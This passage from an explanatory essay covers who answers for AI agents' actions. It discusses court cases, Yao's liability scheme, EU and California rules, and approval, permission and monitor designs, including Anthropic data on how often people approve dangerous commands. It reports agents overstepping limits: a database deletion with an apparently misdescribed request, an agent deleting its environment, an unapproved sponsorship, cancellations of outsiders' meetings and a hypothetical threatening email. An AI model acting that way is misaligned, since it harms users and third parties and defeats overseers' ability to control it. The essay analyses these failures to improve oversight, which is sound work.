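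Elish and Tim Hwang called an earlier paper on autopilots "Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!", and Longin and colleagues later found something similar with their imaginary driver. But the nearest human doesn't always take the blame. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* notes that outsiders often blame an organisation's leaders because the accident happened on their watch. And when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the story came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also couldn't have known about the overdoses, because the machine indicated that it hadn't delivered the dose.

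This is a reason to distrust early explanations of an accident, especially from a company with a product to protect. Amazon's "user error" explanation may turn out to be fair, but it fits the pattern Elish describes.

We can judge whether it is fair to blame an operator by asking what she knew, how long she had, and what she had the power to change. All three count against the manager, who could have read about the confirmation setting, was in no great hurry, and needed only to switch it on. Suppose her firm had instead told an intern to "keep an eye on" forty calendar agents without giving him the authority to change their settings. If one of them had cancelled on the client, the intern might well have been blamed because he was the person watching. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, he would deserve almost no blame, since he could have done very little to make the cancellation less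 likely.

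## How does the law assign liability when intention cannot be located?

Courts can usually decide who pays for a harm that nobody meant to cause without looking for an intention. A driver owes damages for carelessness, and a manufacturer may owe them for selling a defective product. The decision is harder when a legal rule depends on what somebody knew or intended. In 2020, judges in Singapore had to apply such a rule to trades that two programs had made overnight.

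### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade?

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled on a dispute between Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, a company that traded on it. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update one of its own programs, which could then no longer read prices from other exchanges. The number of orders on Quoine's exchange fell. Its system then classified two customers who had traded with borrowed funds as unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's software had offered to sell at that price, about 10 bitcoin per ether, which was roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

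Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

The majority chose the programmer's. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, and Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had designed nearly all of it. The majority considered whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. He had included the price so that the software would still have a number to work with if the exchange ran out of orders, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price were unlikely. The contracts therefore stood. (The majority also thought that the buyers had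 been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts.)

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, arguing that the court should consider what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and didn't think people who trade through them accept every absurd result. The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade without a human taking a last look, so it would be artificial to imagine one doing so.

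### Why the answer doesn't suit AI agents

Boonen could explain why his software asked for 10 bitcoin, but nobody at the company that built the calendar agent could explain the rule about keeping larger meetings, because nobody there chose it.

The majority treated a deterministic program as one that repeats itself and also as one that does only what its programmer told it to do. B2C2's software fit both descriptions, but a language model can fit the first without the second. With its randomness switched off, it may give the same answer every time, though no programmer selected that answer. The court examined Boonen's mind because he had chosen how the software would respond, and that reason does not apply when an agent chooses its own means. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence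 Systems and the Future of the Law* considers such systems when people deploy them without a human in the loop.

Boonen also worked for the company that made the trades, whereas the calendar agent's programmers work for its vendor, so it would be odd to decide what the manager knew by asking them.

Part of the majority's approach does carry over. The majority counted what the person running a program learned at any time before the contract, and required knowledge only of the type of mistake, not the details. If the manager found out on Monday that her agent drops clients and let it keep running, that would count against her. But if neither she nor the vendor had foreseen this type of error, a court following the majority would find no relevant knowledge. It could still decide the case under Mance's test, which doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the error.

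### Yao's scheme

Yao thinks courts should examine the interaction log instead of trying to determine the mental state of the user or the model. Yao's scheme sorts interactions into three types, one of which has two versions, and matches each to an existing legal doctrine.

| Type of interaction | Example | Doctrine | Who would probably be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the person controls each step | Looking something up in a search engine | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective |
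| Joint planning: the AI pursues the person's goal | Clearing a calendar | Control test | The developer or deployer, for means the agent chose; the user, for means she controlled or knowingly approved |
| Joint planning: the person follows the AI's advice | Citing cases an AI supplied | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional who didn't check, or the developer who hid the uncertainty |
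| Autonomous drift: the agent takes up a new aim | A companion chatbot that starts encouraging self-harm | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

Under the control test, an employer who controls how a worker does the job must generally pay for harm the worker causes. A customer who only specifies the result has hired an independent contractor, and generally doesn't have to pay for harm caused by the contractor's methods. "Frolic and detour" concerns employees who stray from their work. If a delivery driver goes slightly out of his way for a coffee and hits someone, that is a detour, and his employer may still be liable. If he takes the van to visit a friend in another city, that is a frolic, and his employer generally isn't liable.

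The log check that separates a means from a new goal is one of four questions Yao would ask about a harmful step:

1. Did a person supply a goal?
2. Does a chain of means connect that goal to the step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and its permissions?
4. Was the step high-risk, for example because it affected an outsider, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

For Tuesday's cancellation, the answer to the first two questions is yes. The third is arguable, since the manager had given the agent access to her calendar and email but hadn't mentioned clients. The fourth is probably a yes, because the agent cancelled on an outsider without asking. The cancellation was a means to her goal, so the control test applies. She didn't choose the means, so most of the liability would fall on the company that let the agent make such cancellations without asking.

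Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which gives developers four duties:

- **Verification gates:** the agent describes any high-risk act and gets the user's confirmation first.
- **Epistemic transparency:** when someone might rely on the agent's advice, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- **Runtime grounding:** during a long task, the agent checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
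- **Forensic logging:** whoever controls the records keeps a tamper-evident history of prompts, tool calls and approvals.

If a company's log is missing or incomplete, a court could hold that against the company. A user who knowingly switches an agent to autonomous mode may have to bear more of the loss, but Yao doesn't think this should excuse a developer whose agent then defames a stranger.

### The lawyers who cited invented cases

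Yao's example of a person following an AI's advice is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in which the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023) reports that Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. They also had to notify their client and each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions.

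Under Yao's scheme, the lawyers supplied the goal, ChatGPT supplied the legal authorities, and the lawyers filed them. Liability then depends on what the lawyers could see. If the software presented invented cases as real ones it had retrieved, without any warning, its developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If it displayed a warning to check the cases and the lawyers didn't, they would be mainly at fault.

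Castel didn't have to divide the fault in this way. In the *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, he accepted that lawyers may use reliable AI tools but said that court rules give them a "gatekeeping role". A lawyer misled by an interface might recover money from its developer, but the court would hardly excuse him, since he can check whether a case exists. (A doctor usually finds it much harder to check a recommended diagnosis.) So the case supports Yao's view that professionals must check AI advice, but it doesn't test the proposal to divide fault between them and developers.

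The case also depended partly on a state of mind. The encyclopedia article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* says Castel found "subjective bad faith". According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, the lawyers stood by the research and began to admit the truth only after Castel ordered them to explain why one of them shouldn't be sanctioned. Their later conduct was enough to show bad faith, whether or not ChatGPT had meant to deceive anyone.

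### Should a vague instruction reduce what the user owes?

Suppose a second manager had typed, "Where two meetings clash, cancel the smaller one." She chose the means, so under the control test she would bear more of the loss than the first manager, who typed only "clear next week's calendar conflicts", even though she had thought harder about her request. A rule like this rewards vague instructions, and the die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that some people would take advantage of it.

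Assigning a larger share of liability to users who knowingly give up control deals with some deliberate vagueness, but not with people who simply don't bother to think. The comparison with contractors is also incomplete, because nobody can collect damages from the calendar agent. A customer can fairly escape liability for a builder's methods partly because the injured person can sue the builder, who may have money or insurance.

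Yao's rule still has some merit, because the manager can't inspect how the agent prioritizes meetings, while the developer can add a confirmation request that protects every user. That is a good reason to make the developer pay a share, but it doesn't justify excusing the manager, who could also have prevented the loss.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that using software instead of a person doesn't lower someone's duty of care. If the manager's human assistant had cancelled on the client while doing his job, her firm couldn't have escaped liability just by saying it hadn't told him how to do it. They would treat the software in the same way. They add that if an AI agent makes a contract for someone, that person can't object that he didn't know what it was doing. The man whose agent bought the Davos sponsorship therefore couldn't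 object just that he was asleep, but he could argue that a reasonable organiser would have doubted the agent's authority.

Ayres and Balkin think today's AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so they borrow two methods from existing law. The first is to ascribe an intention. In some civil cases, the law treats a person who acts knowing that a result is practically certain as having wanted it. Ayres and Balkin would similarly presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to judge conduct by an objective standard, usually reasonable care, whatever the person had in mind. They would apply this standard to the people and companies that design, maintain and use the program.

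The first method treats a merely foreseen harm as if it were intended. Under this presumption, the calendar agent intended to annoy the client, even though it didn't by Ward and colleagues' test. That is tolerable if the presumption is used only to decide who pays.

Ayres and Balkin also explain that the law sometimes requires proof of a person's actual state of mind because people might otherwise be afraid to say valuable things. In the United States, for example, public figures who sue for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give software the same protection, since it isn't afraid of lawsuits. But its developers are, and they might make a chatbot refuse to discuss any politician's criminal record. Requiring only reasonable safeguards, as Ayres and Balkin propose, should limit this problem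 but probably won't remove it.

A court could use their approach without first settling whether software can intend anything. But under an objective standard of care, the victim bears the loss when everyone has taken reasonable care. Strict product liability goes further, because the victim must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

### The rules in December 2026

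California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to the manager as well as the vendor.

However, the law doesn't specify who owes what. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. A developer may argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, because that is an argument about foreseeability, even though it sounds a lot like the argument the law forbids.

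The European Union has chosen strict liability for some kinds of harm. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) explains that the revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI. Manufacturers are liable for defects regardless of fault, including defects that arise after sale while the product is still under their control. Courts may presume that a product was defective if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. They may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons.

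These presumptions should help someone who can't find out why an agent acted as it did, but the Directive doesn't cover every loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The Directive therefore wouldn't cover the money spent on the Davos sponsorship. It covers lost data unless the data was used for professional purposes, so it wouldn't help a company like PocketOS.

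A manufacturer may also have a "development risk" defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have chosen to keep this defence, including Germany, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. A developer might argue that no test would have revealed a particular choice by its agent. This defence will be weaker if courts look at the type of error, as the majority did in *Quoine*, because people already know that agents sometimes choose bad means.

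EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, a date the EU recently corrected, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). By late this summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed their laws. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. On 4 December, *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament. The Directive doesn't apply directly, so people harmed in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

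Older products stay under the old rules too, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. That could matter a great deal for agents, because their developers change them often. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, and Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back.

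### Crimes that require intent

Courts can use strict liability or a standard of reasonable care to decide who pays damages, but many serious crimes require the accused to have had a particular state of mind. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents can increasingly do things that would be illegal if a human did them.

Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to get a tenant to pay his overdue rent. The agent emails the tenant, threatening to have him beaten up, and the landlord never sees the message. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court decided that to convict someone of making threats, prosecutors must show that he had some awareness of how threatening his words were. The landlord had no such awareness. By Ward and colleagues' test, the agent may have intended to frighten the tenant as a means of getting the rent, but prosecutors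 can't charge it because it isn't a legal person. There might be a crime if one person had both the responsibility for the agent and the intention to frighten, but here they are split between the landlord and the agent.

Ayres and Balkin would hold the people who design, maintain and use AI programs to a standard of reasonableness, instead of requiring proof of purpose, knowledge or recklessness. That makes sense for damages. In a criminal trial, it could mean convicting the landlord of an intentional crime because he was careless. Ayres and Balkin argue that considering a person's state of mind protects human liberty, and that reason applies to the landlord even though it doesn't apply to his software. A separate, lesser offence of carelessly running a dangerous agent would be fairer.

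Another suggestion is to attribute intentions to software for limited purposes. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. Treating the conduct as intentional might help a court decide a civil claim against the company behind the system, but it can't establish that the landlord had a guilty mind.

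Making the agent a legal person wouldn't solve the problem either. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. Some AI agents have no identifiable human in that position.

The landlord's case would be different if he had told the agent to do whatever it took and not tell him about it. The *Quoine* judgment treats shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge, called "Nelsonian knowledge" after the admiral who put a telescope to his blind eye. *Quoine* was a civil case, but many criminal courts reason similarly about people who avoid finding out. This reasoning applies only if the landlord suspected what the agent would do, not if he was merely busy. When no human intended or suspected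 the crime, designing agents to obey the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would help the tenant more than a prosecution that is likely to fail.

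## How should oversight be designed so that someone answers for each step?

A firm can decide before any lawsuit who answers for an agent's actions, most simply by adding an approval step, where the agent must stop until a person allows the next act. Suppose that on Tuesday the calendar agent had displayed "Delete event 4471?" and the manager had clicked Allow. The firm's records would show that she approved the cancellation. But she had no idea what event 4471 was, so in Anscombe's terms she intentionally allowed a deletion without intentionally cancelling on the client.

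### What makes an approval the approver's own

A step becomes the approver's own only if she knows what it is and what it will do, has a real alternative, and has time to decide. A patient's consent to surgery counts only under much the same conditions.

A more informative request would be "Cancel Tuesday's meeting with the client and email her an apology? You can't unsend the email." The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises companies to keep such requests short and make the risk clear, instead of showing people long logs. In one example, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy explains in plain language that a complicated command will back up a database and leave the original unchanged. The approver must also be able to judge what she reads. IMDA notes that people who have an agent write software may lack the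 expertise to review the code.

A clear approval request can still be wrong, because the agent often writes the description of what it wants to do. If the PocketOS agent's confession is accurate, any request it made to Crane would have been for permission to delete a *staging* volume. He might well have agreed and still lost his production database. It would be safer for the hosting company's system to fill in what the volume contains.

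The approver needs an alternative she can realistically choose. If the manager needs a clear calendar by noon and her only options are Allow and Abandon Task, she hasn't chosen between the two meetings. A third button, "Keep the client and move the review", would give her that choice. An employer can also take the choice away. A clerk who has to get through 300 approvals an hour has a Reject button but can rarely use it.

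How much time she needs to review a request depends on the act and on how many other requests are waiting. Ten seconds is plenty for approving a change to a lunch, but not for finding out whether a database is in use, or for thinking about a lunch change when it is the two-hundredth request.

A person who gives an approval that fails these conditions still bears some responsibility. The manager is answerable for clicking Allow without finding out what event 4471 was, and her director can fairly ask why she did so.

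### Control without a button

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for "meaningful human control" over an autonomous system, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behavior responds to the relevant human reasons. Tracing means that its actions can be traced back to at least one person who understands the system.

The cancellation on Tuesday fails both. The agent would have cancelled on the client no matter how much the manager cared about her, so it wasn't tracking the manager's reasons. And nobody, including its programmers, understood that the agent would keep the larger meeting.

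A system can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. A programmer may fully understand a ten-line script that deletes the shorter of any two overlapping meetings, but the script doesn't take into account why people are holding them. An agent might also do exactly what the manager would want all week without anyone understanding how. The second case is more tempting because nothing seems wrong until the agent handles a clash badly, and then nobody can explain why it did.

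Neither condition requires approval. A "do not move" mark that the software enforces gives the manager some control over the client meeting even while she is asleep. The airline desk agent whom Vallor and Vierkant describe could press Confirm for every passenger and still have no control over how the computer rebooks them. An approval step is therefore one way to give people control, but it works only if the person's answer lets her reasons affect what happens next.

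It is harder to say *whose* reasons an agent should track. The manager wants to see the client, her director wants everyone at the budget review, and the client wants the manager to show up. An agent that follows the manager's wishes perfectly might still treat the client badly. Someone has to decide which reasons take priority, and for an office calendar, that decision belongs more naturally to the firm than to the agent.

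### Six designs

| Design | How it works | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each act | The agent stops before everything it does | Constant interruption | People click without reading |
| Approving a plan | The agent sets out its means first, and the person edits or rejects them | A delay at the start | The plan is vague, or the agent departs from it |
| Permissions limited by task | The agent gets only the access the job needs | Setting up the access, and stalled jobs when it is too narrow | The access is wider than anyone realised |
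| Spending caps | Software blocks payments above a limit, or sends them to a person | Some legitimate purchases have to wait | Many small payments, or promises the cap doesn't count |
| Independent review | Somebody who didn't ask for the work checks it | A second person's time | Each person relies on the other to have looked properly |
| Interaction logs | Software records instructions, messages, acts and approvals | Storage, and less privacy for users | Nobody reads the log until the damage is done |

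Plan approval suits delegation best, since the person left the planning to the agent. But what the manager approves depends on how specific the plan is. If she accepts "where two meetings clash, keep the larger", she intends the rule but may not have thought of the client. If the plan lists the meetings the agent would cancel, and she reads the list, she intends those cancellations.

Permissions and caps don't depend on anyone paying attention at the right moment. IMDA therefore prefers limits that software enforces to instructions the agent is supposed to follow. It also advises against letting users give an agent more authority than they have themselves, which is Garcia-Godinez's point about the neighbour's house. But someone still has to set the limits correctly. Crane's token was a permission too, and a cap would have stopped Heyneman's sponsorship only if it covered agreements to pay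 as well as payments.

Without a log, it may be impossible to find out whether anyone approved a step, though logs alone prevent very little. A log should record what the agent read and did, because its written reasoning may not be what led to its choice.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, and even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them, so these rates alone don't show that users approve requests without checking them.

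In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose, and people might check more carefully when they do. But the testers were also paid and knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

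Many users skip permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and the share passed 40% by about the 750th session, according to Resilient Cyber. The more experienced users may still have been supervising. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they also interrupt the agent more often. They may be treating it like a trusted employee, whom they leave alone until something looks odd. This works if the user is watching and the mistake takes a while, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

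People seem much less compliant about plans than about single requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent presents and 3% of its single requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, but plans could also be wrong more often, or users could be treating a first plan as a draft. Any of these would be a reason to ask for approval at the planning stage, since a person who sends back a plan has at least affected what happens next.

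### When software does the approving

Anthropic's auto mode replaces repeated user approvals with an automated check. A second program reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment (937).

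A human approver placed behind good software may add very little protection, though the record would then include a person's name. In the experiment, the check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused six of those. Using both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may choose their mode based on how risky the work is. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. Still, the gap in the experiment is so large that manual approval of every command is hard to defend as the safer option.

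Requiring a person to approve each step is easier to defend as a way of making someone answerable, but only if the approvals are real. When an automated check lets a command through, nobody has approved that command. The people who chose to rely on the check and decided what it should block can answer for those decisions, just as a person who hires a bookkeeper answers for hiring her but not for each entry. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

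### Every act, or only the irreversible ones?

Suppose the manager's agent reorganises a department's calendar in one session of 400 acts. Forty of the acts are irreversible, mostly emails to outsiders. One act in 40 is a mistake, so we expect ten mistakes, one of them irreversible. A reversible mistake takes 5 minutes to fix, while an irreversible one leads to 600 minutes of apologies and lost work. Each request for approval takes the manager 10 seconds.

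These figures are invented, but we can borrow the rates for catching mistakes from Anthropic's experiment. Say she catches 17% of mistakes in her first 50 requests and 5% after that. If she has to approve all 400 acts, her average is

(50 × 17% + 350 × 5%) / 400 = 6.5%.

If she approves only the 40 irreversible acts, she never gets past the early stage and catches 17% of the mistakes among them.

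| Expected cost in minutes | No approvals | Every act | Irreversible acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests | 0 | 67 | 7 |
| Reversible mistakes | 45 | 42 | 45 |
| Irreversible mistakes | 600 | 561 | 498 |
| Total | 645 | 670 | 550 |

Approving every act comes out slightly worse than approving nothing, because it takes more time than she saves by catching a few mistakes. Even if she didn't tire and kept catching 17% throughout, the total for approving every act would fall only to 602 minutes, still more than 550.

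Fewer requests also give her more time to read each one. If she spent a minute on each of the 40 irreversible acts, she would recover the extra time once she caught more than 22.5% of the mistakes. If she caught half, the total would fall to 385 minutes. That seems achievable, since a manager is more likely to recognise a client's name than a tester is to recognise a dangerous command in someone else's project, but nobody has measured how many mistakes a manager would catch.

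Approving everything would be better in this example only if each reversible mistake took more than about three and a half hours to undo. That could happen if mistakes build on one another, so that undoing the first means undoing the next thirty.

The scheme depends on sorting acts correctly, and the Tuesday example shows how that can go wrong. Deleting a calendar entry is easy to reverse, but sending the client an apology is not. IMDA draws the same contrast between an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be rescheduled, and one that emails people outside the organisation. The approval step should therefore come before the apology is sent, and the approval request should mention the meeting.

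### Who may sign off code

Programmers have had to settle these questions sooner than most people because AI agents now write much of the code they review. Contributions to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, carry a "Signed-off-by" line in which the contributor certifies that the code may legally be included. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line. A human submitter must add it, review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

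The same document makes the submitter's job more feasible. When an AI assistant finds a bug that isn't trivial, it must try to reproduce the bug, then write a fix and check that it works. It must also disclose anything it couldn't test. These steps give the submitter some of the knowledge she needs. The assistant must never send anything itself, so nothing goes out until she sends it.

The rule relies on honesty, because nobody can see whether a submitter read the code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, promised to draft one without committing to enforce it. The signature does guarantee that there is somebody to ask. If the operator of MJ Rathbun had submitted code to matplotlib on these terms, Shambaugh would have known from the start whom he was dealing with, though the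 rule wouldn't have stopped the agent from publishing a blog post about him.

On GitHub, a website where programmers work on shared code, teams can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges a pull request (a proposed change), and authors can't approve their own. If a programmer asks GitHub's agent, Copilot, to write the change, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that her approval won't count toward the required number, so someone else has to approve it. Without this rule, she could request a change from Copilot and approve it herself, bypassing a requirement meant to involve two people. GitHub in effect treats the person who set the goal as an author, even if she wrote none of the code.

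The rule has exceptions. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* notes that a project's owners and administrators can merge a change that nobody has approved. Since September, administrators can also let Copilot's approval count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files.

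Copilot can also review changes that the Copilot agent wrote (GitHub, 2026), and the September announcement doesn't exclude those changes from the new option. If a team requires only one approval and Copilot's counts, an agent's change might be merged without human approval. That may be fine for a spelling correction, but if a team wants a person to answer for a change that matters, it should require at least one human approval, as Amazon's peer-review rule presumably does for production access.

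People keep relaxing such rules for convenience. By default, Copilot's changes don't start a project's automated workflows until a person clicks a button, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. In March 2026, GitHub added a setting to skip the click, since waiting for it slows down testing (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Skipping it is reasonable for some projects, but the administrator who changes the setting, perhaps months before anything goes wrong, is then the person to ask about it.

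### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched IMDA's framework in January 2026, at Davos of all places. It is guidance and not law, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first in the world to guide companies comprehensively on using agents responsibly. IMDA recommends human approval for four kinds of act:

- high-stakes acts, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may create legal liability
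- irreversible acts, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual acts, such as opening a database outside the agent's job
- acts the user has chosen to be asked about, such as purchases above a certain price.

For the riskiest acts, IMDA suggests making people write down a justification before they approve or reject. That amounts to asking Anscombe's "Why?" before the act, when the answer can still change what happens. Requiring a written justification would make no sense for something as minor as rescheduling a lunch.

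In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a business software company, sorted its work this way. It scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review the work. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent isn't used for the remaining 10%, such as changes to live systems, a rule that would have kept Kiro from deleting its environment.

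IMDA also recommends that an agent refuse to act if it can't reach the person who is supposed to approve. That would have helped Heyneman, who was asleep, by delaying the sponsorship until morning.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, published by the European Commission, will require human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies must design each of these systems so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and asylum.

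None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. In general, systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The manager's calendar agent is very unlikely to count as high-risk.

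Article 14 has much the same weakness as the FDA's test of independent review, because it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Telling people about automation bias is a modest remedy, since even training didn't fully protect the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial from planted errors. A regulator could ask companies for the result of a test like Anthropic's, which would show whether a particular set of overseers notices problems.

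### Dividing up the calendar job

In the calendar example, the manager is the user, her firm is the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work), and the company that built the agent is the developer. The three could sensibly divide the work as follows.

| | Manager (user) | Her firm (deployer) | Agent's builder (developer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | States what she wants and which meetings must stay | Decides which jobs staff may give to agents | Makes the agent ask when a word like "clear" has several meanings |
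| Plan | Reads the proposed changes and corrects them | Sets priorities, such as clients before internal reviews | Makes the agent list the meetings and people affected before it starts |
| Permissions | Connects only the calendar and email accounts the job needs | Sets the most an agent may do without asking | Enforces those limits in software, with cautious defaults |
| Step | Answers for the steps she knowingly approves | Answers for the kinds of step it lets through without approval | Answers for steps that break a limit or that the agent misdescribed |

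In the bottom row, someone answers for every step. The manager answers for the cancellation if she knowingly approved it. The firm answers if it allowed agents to cancel external meetings unasked. The developer answers if the agent got around a block, or asked permission to "tidy" the calendar when it was about to email a client. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would also make the developer responsible for confirming high-risk acts.

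On Tuesday, several of the boxes were empty. The setting that makes the agent ask before cancelling on outsiders was off, so the client's complaint raises the questions of why the developer left it off by default, why the firm let each employee decide whether to use it, and why the manager didn't turn it on. Each party can answer only its own question, and a good answer from one doesn't excuse the others.

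Small users won't have a firm to set policy for them. Heyneman was both user and deployer, so the developer's defaults mattered more to him than they would to a firm's employee. Every agent also needs an identifiable owner who can actually shut it down, even if it no longer acts on anyone's behalf, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* argues. If the manager leaves the firm and her agent keeps tidying a calendar nobody uses, her successor should know who owns the agent.

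### Does a signature just create a scapegoat?

A company that must name a person for every step may name someone just to take the blame. It could have a junior employee approve hundreds of actions a day that she can't judge, then produce the log with her name on it when one goes wrong. She would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent.

This is a serious objection to sign-off as many companies would probably practise it. The answer is to make the company show that the approver could have done the job. The European Commission's *Article 26* will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under a rule like that, assigning the intern to watch forty calendar agents without power over their settings would be evidence against his firm.

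It also helps to ask how other people would have done in the same position. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command. If one of them had been an employee approving a real command, it would have been unfair to treat her mistake as a personal failing, because about six in seven people made it. A firm can measure how often its own approvers make such mistakes by planting harmless test requests among the real ones. Once it knows that they miss most of the requests they should reject, it has to answer for continuing to rely on them.

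Monitoring the people who approve an agent's actions could weaken oversight if it penalizes careful reviewers. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast responses may be signs of rubber-stamping. It also suggests looking for people whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. But if everyone else in an office clicks Allow without reading, the outlier will be the one person who reads the requests. If the firm treats her slowness as a problem, she may stop reading them too, leaving no one to check what the agent does.

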